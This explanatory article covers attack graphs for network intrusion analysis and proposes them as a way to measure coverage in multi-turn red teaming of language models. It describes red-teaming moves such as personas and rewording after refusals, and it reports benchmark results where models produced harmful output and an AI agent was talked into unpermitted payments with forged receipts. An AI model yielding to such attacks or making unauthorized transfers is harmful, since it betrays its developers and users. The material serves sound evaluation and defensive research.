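# Attack graph methods for measuring coverage in conversational red teaming

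## What attack graphs, conversational red teaming and coverage are

An attack graph is a diagram or data structure that shows the ways an intruder could move through a computer system. Its nodes are conditions or states of the system, such as the intruder being able to run programs on a web server. Its edges are the intruder's actions, each leading from one condition or state to another. Network defenders draw attack graphs because serious break-ins tend to be chains of small steps, and because a graph lets them record which chains they have examined.

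People who test language models have a similar record-keeping problem. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get a model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse, often over a conversation of many messages. They then have to report how much of what could go wrong they tried, which is usually called coverage. Conversations also have states and steps between them, so attack graphs are a natural way to represent them.

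### A two-step intrusion

Take a company with a public web server and, behind it, a database server that accepts connections only from the web server. Both machines run software with a known flaw. An intruder on the open internet uses the flaw in the web server to run programs there, and from that position uses the flaw in the database software to read the customer records. As an attack graph this has three nodes and two edges:

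access to the web server → control of the web server → customer records

The whole sequence from start to finish is a path.

A vulnerability scanner on the same network would produce a plain list with two entries. The list is accurate, but an analyst with nothing else to go on might well put off the database repair, since nobody on the internet can reach that machine. What the list lacks is the connection: control of the web server is what makes the database reachable. Now suppose an administrator blocks all traffic between the two servers. Both flaws stay on the list, yet the path to the customer records is gone. (On real networks, software generates the graph from scan results and firewall rules.)

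Attack trees are an older, related method that people often confuse with attack graphs. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace them to Weiss's 1991 diagram of the ways to obtain administrator privileges on a UNIX system. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller and smaller sub-goals until only basic actions remain. The attacker needs only one of the sub-goals in an OR split but all of them in an AND split. In the example, "read the customer records" might split by OR into "steal a backup" and "go in through the web server". The second sub-goal would then split by AND into "take over the web server" and "exploit the database".

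An attack tree breaks one goal into subgoals. A plain AND node doesn't specify the order of its steps, although some later variants add an ordered version. An attack graph follows the state of the system from step to step, can hold many goals at once, and can contain loops that return to an earlier state. Kordy and colleagues note that models with cycles commonly lead to "state space explosion", where the number of states grows too fast to analyse, and that trees and other loop-free diagrams avoid it. This matters for red teaming conversations, which loop constantly because a tester who meets a refusal can go back and try again.

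### Turns, moves, judges and attack success rate

The target model is the language model under test, with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its safeguards. A turn is one message from the tester and the model's reply. A move is the type of approach the tester uses in one turn, for example adopting a persona, rewording a request after a refusal, or asking for slightly more than last time. Testers record a move as a label, without the wording, so quite different messages can count as the same move.

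Somebody then has to decide whether a reply counts as a failure of the model. That is the judge, who may be a person but is more often another language model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, write the judge as a function that takes the attacker's prompt and the model's response and returns 1 for a harmful response or 0 otherwise. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that score 1:

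ASR = attempts the judge counts as successful ÷ all attempts

The numerator and denominator of this fraction both depend on choices the evaluator makes. The numerator depends on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. Song and colleagues ran the same benchmark against a small DeepSeek model and got an ASR of 83.3% with one automated judge and 26.6% with another. When people checked a sample of the model's responses, they mostly agreed with the judge that gave the higher ASR, but that judge had also flagged 60% of the harmless responses as harmful.

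The denominator of an attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as one attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), which presents an automated multi-turn attacker, scores only the last turn, on the grounds that counting a success at any turn gives a single attack several chances. The security company Gray Swan reports the results of its public red-teaming competitions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For the November 2026 competition, an attempt is one user message, and 2.8% of about 5.7 million messages broke a model. Counted by person, 1,179 of 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once. Both figures are correct, but such differences in counting make ASRs hard to compare across publications.

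### Why conversations need their own tests

Many widely used safety benchmarks send one prompt and score one response. A conversation gives testers much more to vary. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing the components of multi-turn attacks, lists the decisions involved: what to send, how to use the model's earlier replies, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop. The number of possible routes also grows quickly with length. Eight possible moves give eight one-turn tests but 262,144 six-move sequences, without counting the different ways the model might reply.

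The size of the practical difference shows in a comparison by the network-equipment company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers, each with 2,006 single-turn prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks. Six of the results:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
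| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off have the same score in the single-turn column, but in the multi-turn column they are the best and the worst of all 15 models.

The Nova row is odd because an attacker with several turns can always stop after one, so extra turns alone cannot make a model safer. The two sets of attacks must also differ in some other way, perhaps in what they ask for or how good they are. Cisco's researchers picked their prompts partly for high success rates. The table is therefore good evidence that a single-turn score does not predict a multi-turn score, but weaker evidence about how much harm the additional turns do by themselves.

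*MultiBreak* comes closer to isolating the effect of multiple turns. It contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, built around 2,665 distinct harmful intents. Song and colleagues trained language models to write attacks, tested the attacks on other models, kept those that worked, rewrote the borderline ones and retrained the attack-writing models on the results. A separate attack generator then wrote single-turn prompts for the same intents. The multi-turn versions succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the conversations got longer. In the topic categories where single-turn prompts did worst, moving to six turns raised the ASR by up to 44.8%. The comparison still somewhat favours the conversations, because they had already been selected for success and a different system wrote the single-turn prompts. The scripts are also fixed in advance, so they cannot react to the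 target model's replies, which is a large part of what a human attacker does.

All the models in Cisco's table now have successors. The newest public figures, from Gray Swan, are much lower. One attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. But the front page of Gray Swan's tracker combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks into one number per model, so readers can't tell from it whether the gap between the two kinds of attack has closed.

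### Coverage is a fraction of something

Coverage is the share of a reference set that the testers tested, and the reference set is the stated list of things they could have tested:

coverage = members of the reference set tested ÷ all members of the reference set

A coverage figure has no meaning without its denominator, because the same testing can produce very different figures depending on the reference set. Suppose a team recognises eight moves and runs twelve conversations of three turns each. No two conversations follow the same sequence, but together they use only four of the moves. If the reference set is the list of moves, coverage is 4 out of 8, or 50%. If it is the 64 possible transitions from one move to the next (a move can follow itself), and the conversations contain ten different transitions, coverage is about 16%. If it is the 512 possible three-move paths, coverage is about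 2%.

Published benchmarks often use "coverage" in yet another sense. Song and colleagues claim "diverse coverage" for *MultiBreak*, meaning coverage of harmful topics, which they sort into 26 categories such as phishing and risky medical advice. Topic coverage is a sensible goal, but a benchmark could include every topic on the list and approach them all in the same way.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index for language models on December 1, handles the reference set more openly. The company published a taxonomy of five risk areas alongside the index and marked the parts that it does not yet test. Data protection, human-AI interaction and bias are all "future scope", as are some items in the two areas it does test, such as malicious tool calls. Readers can see what is missing, but they cannot calculate what percentage of the risks the index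 covers. Four of the 15 risk types on the page are in scope, but 15 can't serve as the total because Artificial Analysis describes these types as examples, not an exhaustive list.

### Why a success rate is not a coverage figure

If a tester writes 500 variants of one role-play approach and the target model refuses them all, the ASR is 0%. Coverage of the eight moves above is one in eight, or 12.5%, and it reached that level with the first variant. The other 499 give the tester more confidence about role-play but no information about the remaining seven moves. If a colleague tries each of the eight moves once on the same model and one works, the ASR is 12.5% and coverage is 100%, though with only one try per move. Anyone who saw only the two success rates would suppose that the testers had examined different models and that the first was much safer.

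Something close to this happened in *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether attackers can get an AI agent to make payments it has no permission to make. At three of its levels, 789 multi-turn attempts in the category "reconnaissance" produced no unpermitted transfers, and 12,730 attempts to obtain a transfer directly produced three. Attempts that relied on forged receipts succeeded 112 times in 2,183. A tester who left out forged receipts would have recorded 18 successes in 32,730 multi-turn attempts, about one in 1,800, and could have reported in good faith that the agent was nearly immune. Forged receipts also needed a conversation to work, succeeding only once in 2,184 single-turn attempts. These results cover one domain, and the successes came from one cluster of sessions, but the example clearly shows how omitting one category can make a large test miss most of the successful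 attacks.

High success rates are no better as a guide to coverage. *AMT-X* (2026), another automated multi-turn attacker, reached an ASR of 97.6% to 100% on a grid of 42 attacks across six models and seven kinds of threat, or at most seven attacks per model. Under a stricter rule, which required the harmful answer to be complete and usable, the rate was 19 to 33 percentage points lower. Results like these show that the models can fail, but not how many different ways there are to make them fail, because an attacker who keeps using one reliable route will score close to 100% without trying most of the others. For a developer who wants to repair the model, the number of routes is more useful than the success rate.

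A conversation graph, whose paths represent possible conversations between a tester and a target model, would supply the reference set that these figures lack. Whether it is worth building depends on whether it makes testing more systematic, so that testers try routes they would otherwise have skipped, whether it makes results more comparable across models, and whether it helps testers report gaps more honestly. Comparing models is complicated because the same path can unfold differently with each one. Reporting gaps is harder than it looks because people have to think of the moves in the graph, and a move that nobody thought of will not appear as a gap. A network scanner, by contrast, finds machines and flaws that exist whether or not anyone thought of them.

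## Building and pruning an attack graph of a network

Security analysts used to draw attack graphs by hand. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing call this tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Software now does most of the work. It gathers facts about the network, matches them against a library of known exploits (single attacker actions that each use a weakness), and chains the exploits into paths.

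### Collecting the facts

The software needs a list of the machines (hosts) on the network, the flaws on each one, and which hosts can connect to which, known as reachability. In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) describe where NetSPA, the attack graph system they built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gets this information. A vulnerability scanner finds the hosts and their flaws. Public databases supply what each flaw lets an attacker do, and firewall configuration files supply the rules for which hosts can connect. NetSPA imports this data automatically, so an administrator has to type in only the topology, meaning the gateways and the links between parts of the network.

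Reachability takes a lot of computation because every pair of hosts must be checked separately, and the result can differ by port and protocol. Early NetSPA prototypes computed all the results before building the graph. The 2005 version computes each result only when it is needed to build the graph.

Lippmann and colleagues found that the databases also contain inconsistencies and lack some details, so they assumed the worst case, that an attacker will exploit any flaw they can reach. In support, they cite an analysis of flaws announced in the first half of 2004, roughly 70% of which were easy to exploit because working code was available or unnecessary. The assumption tends to give the graph too many paths. It also treats hard and easy exploits alike, unless an analyst later assigns probabilities to the paths.

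### Preconditions, effects and chaining

Each exploit in the library is a template with preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Jha and colleagues split both into a part about the attacker and a part about the network. One of their templates describes a flaw in a remote-login service. The attacker must already have user-level access on a source host but not yet have full control of the target. The target must be running the service, and the source must be able to connect to it. Afterwards the attacker has full control of the target, and its login service has stopped running.

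The template names no particular machines. The software tries every source and target that fit, so a single template can produce thousands of edges on a large network.

The software can chain exploits in either direction. Forward search starts from the attacker's position, applies every exploit whose preconditions hold, adds the effects, and repeats until nothing new appears. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) described one of the earliest attack graph systems, and the tool that grew out of it uses forward search. Backward search starts from the attacker's goal, looks for exploits that would achieve it, and then looks for exploits that would supply their preconditions. It skips flaws that are irrelevant to the goal. Forward search is better for an analyst who wants to know everything an attacker could reach.

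The software can store the attack graph in two main forms. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023), a survey of 70 such models, calls them state-enumeration graphs (state graphs from here on) and dependency graphs.

### Three hosts as a state graph

Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, use a small network with a web server, a file server and a database server. Anyone on the internet can connect to the web and file servers, but only those two servers can connect to the database server. Each server has a flaw that an attacker could exploit to take control of it.

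In a state graph, each node describes the whole situation, which here means the complete list of servers under the attacker's control. The graph has seven nodes and nine edges:

| Servers the attacker controls | Servers the attacker can take next |
|---|---|
| None | Web, file |
| Web | File, database |
| File | Web, database |
| Web and file | Database |
| Web and database | File |
| File and database | Web |
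| All three | None |

Three yes/no conditions allow 2³ = 8 combinations. The attacker can't reach the one in which they control only the database, because they have to go through another server to get there. In general, *n* conditions allow up to 2ⁿ states. If the company had 19 public servers instead of two, there would be 20 conditions and 1,048,575 reachable states, one short of the maximum. Most of those states differ only in which unneeded servers the attacker controls.

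The standard method for building state graphs comes from a 2002 paper by Sheyner and colleagues, which Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint. It uses a model checker, a program that takes a formal model of a system and a property the system should have, and searches for a way to break the property. Here the property would be "the attacker never controls the database". An ordinary model checker stops at one counterexample, which amounts to one attack. Sheyner and colleagues modified a model checker called NuSMV to return all of them. The modified program:

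1. finds every state that the attacker can reach from the start;
2. keeps the states from which some path leads to a state that breaks the property;
3. keeps the transitions between those states.

They proved that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning it contains every attack in the model, and succinct, meaning every state and edge in it belongs to at least one attack.

The number of reachable states can be far below the maximum. The first test network needed 91 bits to describe, which allows 2⁹¹ states, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them, and the program finished in about five seconds. After the researchers added two hosts, four exploits, several flaws and more flexible firewall settings, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190 and the running time to two hours. Model checking took five minutes of that, and the researchers' own code for generating the graph took most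 of the rest.

More computing power helps up to a point. Li and Hale split the search for a state graph across the machines of a computing cluster. Their test network had 150 computers, 20% of them vulnerable, and its graph had 5,859,375 states and took up 13.5 GB. A vulnerable server with two vulnerable workstations behind it has five possible states: nothing taken, the server alone, the server with either workstation, or all three. Nine such groups, plus a tenth with one workstation and therefore three states, give 5⁹ × 3 = 5,859,375 states. The same arithmetic gives exactly the reported 56,640,625 edges. The state graph stores every combination of the groups' states, even though nothing that happens in one group affects any other.

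Two cluster machines built this graph in 137 seconds and spent about half that time merging their partial graphs. With three or four machines, both the merging and the whole job took longer. The extra memory is useful, but the number of states still multiplies with every group an analyst adds.

### Monotonicity and dependency graphs

Also in 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed avoiding the explosion by assuming monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses a capability once gained. If that holds, an attacker who takes the web server can use it in every later step, whether they took the file server before or after it and whatever else they control. The software can therefore store each condition once, along with the exploits that lead from some conditions to others, in a dependency graph.

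For the same three hosts, the dependency graph has one node for control of each server and one for each of four exploits:

- internet → web server
- internet → file server
- web server → database
- file server → database

An exploit needs all of its preconditions, like an AND node in an attack tree, while a condition needs only one of the exploits that lead to it, like an OR node. The attacker can therefore gain the database through either of the last two exploits. Not counting the facts from the scan, the dependency graph has seven nodes, the same number as the state graph. But with 19 public servers, the dependency graph has 58 nodes (20 conditions and 38 exploits), while the state graph has more than a million.

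This saving makes paths harder to count, because a dependency graph doesn't list attacks one by one, and listing them can bring the explosion back. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) describe this happening on a real network of 20 machines with an earlier program that printed separate attack paths.

Monotonicity is also sometimes false. The exploit against the remote-login service stops that service, so the attacker can't use it on the same host later. A program that assumes monotonicity ignores this loss and may draw a path that nobody could follow. The assumption doesn't remove any real paths, though, because ignoring losses, and any requirement that something be absent, can only add to the attacker's options.

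Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that monotonic methods cannot represent some real-world situations, and presents a more expressive one. Ou and colleagues reply, in effect, that the causes of nearly all attacks lie in the network's configuration, so an analyst looking for those causes can ignore the lower-level details. That seems reasonable for networks, where the purpose is usually to find misconfigurations. It is harder to accept for conversations, because a model can refuse on one turn what it allowed on the turn before.

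### How MulVAL derives the graph

MulVAL, the system that Ou and colleagues extended, builds dependency graphs by logical deduction. Its users write the facts and exploits in Datalog, a simple logic programming language made up of facts and if-then rules. Simplified, three of the rules are:

- An attacker on the internet can reach any service that the firewall opens to the internet.
- An attacker who can reach a service with a remotely exploitable flaw can take control of its host.
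- An attacker who controls host A can reach any service on host B that the network lets A connect to.

On the three-host network, the first rule gives the attacker access to the services on the web server and the file server. The second rule turns that access into control of both servers. The third rule, with the web server as A and the database server as B, gives access to the database service, and applying the second rule again gives control of the database. Using the file server as A in the third rule gives a second derivation of the same conclusion.

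Each time a rule succeeds, MulVAL records the rule, its conclusion and the facts it used. A separate program turns each record into a node and links it to those facts. An analyst can then trace an attack on the database back through the graph to the firewall setting or unpatched program that allowed it. MulVAL also stores the conclusions it has reached, which keeps it from running forever when two rules depend on each other's conclusions.

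The third rule determines how the work grows with the size of the network. It has two blanks for hosts, A and B, so on a network of *N* hosts there are about *N*² ways to fill it in, and no other rule has more. Ou and colleagues conclude that the number of derivation steps and the size of the graph are both O(*N*²), meaning that they grow at most in proportion to *N*². Assembling the graph takes O(*N*² log *N*) time because the program must look up existing nodes in a table. In the hardest tests, where every host could connect to every other, the measured time grew somewhat faster than *N*² but slower than *N*³.

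For comparison, Ammann and colleagues gave a bound of O(|A|² · |E|) for their own algorithm, where |A| is the number of conditions and |E| is the number of exploits. Ou and colleagues estimate that this comes to *N*⁶, though they call the estimate very conservative and could find no timings for large networks.

### How large a network the tools can handle

NetSPA went further. Lippmann and colleagues tried it on real networks of up to 3,400 hosts and simulated ones of more than 40,000. *Practical Attack Graph Generation for Network Defense* (2006) then introduced a new form, the multiple-prerequisite graph, whose size grows almost in proportion to that of a typical network. Its largest test, along with those of the other tools:

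| Tool | Form | Test network | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheyner's, in its authors' test | State | 5 hosts, 8 exploits | 68,364 edges in 2 hours |
| Sheyner's, run by Ou and colleagues | State | 10 hosts, 5 flaws each | 10 million edges in about 15 minutes |
| Li and Hale's | State | 150 hosts, 20% vulnerable | 57 million edges in 137 seconds |
| MulVAL | Dependency | 1,000 hosts, all connected to each other | Finished, nearly filling 1 GB of memory |
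| NetSPA, 2006 version | Multiple-prerequisite | More than 50,000 simulated hosts | Under 4 minutes |

These running times can't be compared directly, because the computers span two decades and the layout of a network matters as much as its size. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL and Sheyner's tool on equivalent inputs, but they ran Sheyner's older tool on a weaker machine. The difference in hardware still can't explain why the running time of Sheyner's tool grew exponentially with the number of hosts.

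### Pruning

An attack graph of a thousand hosts is too big to read in any form. Analysts prune it in several ways, but some of these leave a graph that can reliably answer only certain questions.

**Goal-directed slicing** discards everything that can't contribute to a chosen goal. If the goal is the database, a flaw in an isolated printer is removed. Sheyner and colleagues proved that their graph is exhaustive and succinct, so every attack on the chosen goal remains. Attacks on anything else disappear, which is why Lippmann and colleagues preferred a single graph of every host that an attacker could compromise. The reduction can also be small. In the larger of Sheyner's two tests, slicing the finished state space removed only about 4% of the reachable states, leaving 5,948 of 6,190.

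**Merging equivalent hosts** replaces machines that have the same flaws and the same connections with one node. NetSPA does a version of this for reachability by grouping hosts that can reach the same things. In the network with 19 public servers, if all 19 have the same flaw, merging them shrinks the dependency graph from 58 nodes to four. This provably doesn't change whether the attacker can get to the database, as long as no exploit needs two of the servers at once, because any path through one server works equally well through the others. However, merging loses the number of routes. Nineteen two-step routes become one, and a defender can't close it by patching a single server. Merging also relies on the scan, and two servers can look identical to a scanner but differ in a setting it doesn't check.

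**Depth limits** discard every path longer than a fixed number of steps. This can lose important results. A limit of one step, for example, would remove the database from the three-host graph, and with it the only result that matters. Under monotonicity, a limit of *n* steps is safe for a network with *n* conditions, because each useful step must gain the attacker something new. Anyone who sets a lower limit assumes that long attacks are unlikely or not worth finding, and should report the limit with the results.

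**Removing dominated paths** discards an attack if a shorter one reaches the same goal with a subset of its steps. The three-host network has six attacks, counting every order of steps that ends with the attacker compromising the database. Two are direct, and the other four compromise both public servers but use only one of them to get into the database. Under monotonicity, dropping those four doesn't change what the attacker can reach. It also doesn't mislead a defender choosing patches, because a patch that blocks the direct attack also blocks the longer versions of it.

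Comparing attacks only by their exploit types can badly mislead a defender who is trying to detect them. In the smaller of Sheyner's networks, an intruder could take over the database host with three types of exploit, but the intrusion detection system would notice the remote login. An intruder who first took over a neighbouring host could run the same three types from there, where nothing was monitoring the traffic. Every undetected attack in the graph needed this extra step, which looks superfluous when attacks are compared only by exploit type.

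**Removing useless loops** discards circular explanations. On many systems, an attacker with full control of a host can alter its files, and an attacker who can alter its files can plant a program that gives full control. Both rules are correct, but neither explains how the attacker got in. Ou and colleagues propose deleting an edge only if the attacker could not gain its cause without already having its effect, since such an edge supports no valid attack. They show that deleting every edge that closes a loop would remove some edges that belong to real attacks. Their check takes time at most quadratic in the size of the graph, but they had not implemented it in 2006.

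**Minimal cut sets** reduce the graph the most, replacing it with a short list of exploits to block. A cut set is a group of exploits that includes at least one from every path to the goal. In the three-host network, patching either the database flaw or both public servers closes every path. Both options are minimal, meaning no patch in them is redundant, but only the database patch is minimum, meaning no smaller set exists.

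Finding a minimum cut set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every graph. Jha and colleagues offer a greedy shortcut that repeatedly removes the exploit found in the most remaining attacks, until no attacks are left. The resulting set may be larger than the minimum, but they prove a limit on how much larger. A minimal set is much easier to find, although the procedure that Sheyner and colleagues published for it needs a correction. The procedure adds exploits to the set one at a time and stops when the attacker can no longer succeed. If it picked the web server's flaw first and the database's second, it would stop with both, even though the database's flaw alone is enough. A final pass that tries removing each exploit in turn would fix this.

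A cut set provably blocks every path in the graph it was computed from. It does not record how many paths there were or what they looked like, so it helps in deciding what to patch but makes a poor list of things to test.

### What "complete" means

All of these guarantees are relative to the graph's inputs. Sheyner and colleagues prove that a graph is exhaustive in the sense that it contains every attack in the model, which consists of the scanner's findings and the rules people wrote. A complete attack graph therefore contains every path derivable from the scan and the rules, and no others. Less formal writing can obscure this limit. A book chapter that InformIT published on Topological Vulnerability Analysis, another attack graph system, describes the system's output as "a complete map that shows all possible paths" into a network, though the system draws that map from vulnerability scans.

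Missing rules matter as much as missing data, because a graph built without the rules for an attack looks the same as one for a network where that attack is impossible. Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols*, point out that MulVAL's standard rules describe flaws in software but not weaknesses in the protocols that machines use to communicate. Its graphs therefore left out whole families of well-known attacks, including those in which one machine impersonates another on a local network. The standard rules also could not represent wireless links or the shared wiring that connects industrial equipment. Stan and colleagues wrote new rules to fill these gaps.

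*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) measured how large the gaps can be. Stevanovic and Wachter wanted to supply attack graphs to AI agents that search for security flaws. Writing MulVAL rules by hand is slow, so they had two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, draft rules from descriptions of attacks, then checked the web-related ones themselves. The facts came from three standard scanners. They tested the graphs on 54 web-security puzzles from the CyBench benchmark, each with at least one deliberate flaw that a player has to exploit. They read the source code and published solutions to determine which types of flaw had to be exploited in each puzzle, then looked for those types in the graphs.

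| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Every required type of flaw appears in the graph | 28 (51.9%) |
| Some required types appear | 2 (3.7%) |
| No required type appears | 24 (44.4%) |

On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph were what Stevanovic and Wachter call noise paths, which involved none of the required types. The process was fast enough. The median puzzle took 24.9 seconds from scan to graph, including 2.7 seconds for MulVAL's reasoning.

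The noise figure probably makes the graphs look worse than they are, since a path that differs from the published solution may still be a real way in, and the researchers didn't test the paths. The 51.9% is, if anything, too high, because a puzzle counted as fully covered if the right types of flaw appeared anywhere in its paths, whether or not those paths would have worked. The experiment is also weak evidence about long chains. Only four puzzles needed more than one type of flaw, and the graphs fully covered one of them. The experiment tested new rules that language models had drafted, and these may be worse than the hand-written rules in older tools.

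Stevanovic and Wachter list several possible causes for the misses. A scanner may overlook the evidence, the program that translates scan results into facts may drop or mislabel it, or the rules may not include the type of attack. They have not yet worked out how much each contributes. Cross-site scripting, a well-known attack in which the attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser, was the type most often missing, in six puzzles.

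All 54 graphs contained at least one path to a compromised system, including the 24 that included none of the required flaws. Stevanovic and Wachter could identify those 24 because the puzzles came with published solutions, which a company's own network does not have.

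## Scoring the paths in a network attack graph

Even a pruned attack graph usually contains more paths than a company can close at once, so analysts score them to decide what to fix first. A score estimates how exposed a network or a path is. It doesn't record whether anyone has tested the path. These are the main scores, with their values for the three-host network:

| Score | Question | Three-host network |
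|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | What is the least an attacker has to do? | 2 exploits |
| Number of paths | How many ways in are there? | 2 direct ones |
| Weakest attacker | What must an attacker have at the start? | An internet connection |
| Probability of reaching the goal | How likely is an attacker to succeed? | 0.44, if each of the four exploits independently works half the time |
| k-zero-day safety | How many unknown flaws would an attacker need? | 0, because the known flaws are enough |

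### Counting steps and paths

The length of the shortest path is easy to understand but very coarse as a score. Idika and Bhargava (2012), in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, compare two networks. In the first, seven separate routes each reach the goal with a single exploit. In the second, only one route does, and the rest take at least two exploits. Both networks have a shortest path of 1, although the first is plainly easier to attack. An administrator who closed six of its seven routes would not change the score.

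The number of paths would reflect that work, but not how hard each path is. A network with twenty very hard paths may be safer than one with a single easy path. The count also depends on how the analyst drew the graph, since merging identical servers lowers it without changing the network.

Averaging the lengths of the paths is worse. New flaws can add long paths that raise the average, so a network can score better because it has more flaws. To correct for this, Idika and Bhargava divide the average by the number of paths and read several scores together. When the scores conflict, the security engineer has to decide which one matters most.

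The weakest-attacker score, which Pamula and colleagues proposed in 2006, compares networks by what an attacker needs before starting. A network that anyone with an internet connection can break into is less secure than one that also requires an employee's password. The comparison is straightforward only when one list of requirements contains the other. If one network requires a stolen password and another requires access to the building, an analyst must rank those requirements before the score can be used to compare the networks.

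Path scores are still in use. In *Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026), an AI agent that tests networks stores its findings in a graph database and retrieves attack chains with a shortest-path query. In a single run on a synthetic network, three findings rose from medium to critical severity once the graph showed that they led to the main target.

### Combining probabilities

Counting exploits treats them all as equally hard. Probabilistic scores instead give each exploit its own chance of success, assuming the attacker has already met its preconditions, and combine these chances with two rules. Where the attacker needs every step (an AND), the chances multiply:

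P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Where any one of several routes is enough (an OR), the analyst works out the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from 1:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose one route to a database has two steps, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The whole route works with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A second route works with probability 0.3. If the routes are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58.

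Now suppose both routes begin with the same 0.8 step, such as taking over the same web server. The second route has a 0.3 chance overall, so the rest of it must have a chance of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If the attacker takes over the server, at least one of the two continuations works with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.6875. The chance that at least one route works is therefore 0.8 × 0.6875 = 0.55. The earlier figure of 0.58 was too high because it treated the shared step as two independent attempts, when it succeeds or fails once for both routes.

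The error can be much larger than that. In *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013) give an example in which an attacker must succeed at one exploit and then at any one of five others. Each of the six exploits has a 0.5 probability of success. The attacker's overall probability of success is 0.48, but treating the five paths as independent gives 0.76. They also found that paths in the graphs of production networks are rarely independent.

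Routes can also be related without sharing a step in the graph. In the three-host network, both routes end by exploiting the same database flaw, one from the web server and the other from the file server. An attacker who can't make the exploit work from one server probably can't make it work from the other. If the exploit has a 0.5 chance of working from both servers and otherwise works from neither, the overall probability falls from 0.44 to 0.375. Homer and colleagues add nodes to the graph to represent such hidden correlations.

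### Bayesian attack graphs and cycles

A Bayesian attack graph is an attack graph expressed as a Bayesian network, a standard way of calculating the probabilities of events that depend on each other. According to Kordy and colleagues, Liu and Man first proposed the combination in 2005. Each node is true if the attacker reaches it and false otherwise. A table gives the probability that the node is true for each combination of its parents' values, where the parents are the nodes with edges leading into it. An AND node can be true only if all its parents are true, while an OR node needs at least one true parent.

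To find the probability of the goal, the software in effect goes through every combination of outcomes, multiplies the table entries for each, and adds up the products for the combinations in which the attacker succeeds. A shared step is either true or false within one combination, so the software can't count it twice. For the example above, this gives 0.55.

Exact calculation is slow, however, and *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) points out that the general problem is NP-hard. In *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020), Matthews, Mace and colleagues found that one exact method took about as long on a 24-node graph as their own approximate method took on 11,500 nodes. Their approximation was off by 0.011 on average, but they could check this only on graphs of up to 26 nodes. On part of a small example network, the simple AND/OR rules gave 0.7795,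 while the exact answer was 0.7104.

Cycles are a separate difficulty because a Bayesian network can't contain any. Monotonicity removes many cycles from an attack graph, but Muñoz-González (2016) notes in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* that some remain. In Matthews and colleagues' example, an attacker who controls a workstation can attack the web server, and an attacker who controls the web server can infect the workstations. The attacker can enter this cycle at either point.

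Early Bayesian attack graphs removed cycles by deleting edges. This is harmless if attackers can enter the cycle at only one point, because the deleted edge leads back to a point they have already reached. If they can enter at two points, any edge the analyst deletes is part of a route that some attacker could take.

Wang, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, solve this by counting only first arrivals. To score a node, they temporarily remove its outgoing edges so that an attacker cannot leave, return and add to the score again. Matthews and colleagues build a similar rule into their calculation and leave the graph unchanged. Both approaches make sense only because a second visit gains the attacker nothing new. In a conversation, returning to an earlier request after some intervening turns may be what makes it succeed.

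### Where the probabilities come from

These calculations need a probability of success for each exploit, usually taken from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of individual flaws from 0 to 10. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) describes the version then in use, in which assessors rate how remotely an attacker can use the flaw, how complex the attack is, whether the attacker must log in, and how much damage would follow. The resulting score measures severity rather than likelihood, and the potential damage from an exploit has no obvious bearing on whether it works. NIST, the US standards agency, nevertheless says on a project page that CVSS "gives the likelihood that a single attack step is successfully executed".

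Some researchers therefore use only the complexity rating. Matthews and colleagues convert low complexity to a probability of 0.71, medium to 0.61 and high to 0.35. These numbers are weights from the severity score formula, not measured success rates. If they were taken literally, a chain of three low-complexity exploits (0.71³ ≈ 0.36) would be about as likely to succeed as one high-complexity exploit. Matthews and colleagues call the conversion a useful approximation, but "very abstract".

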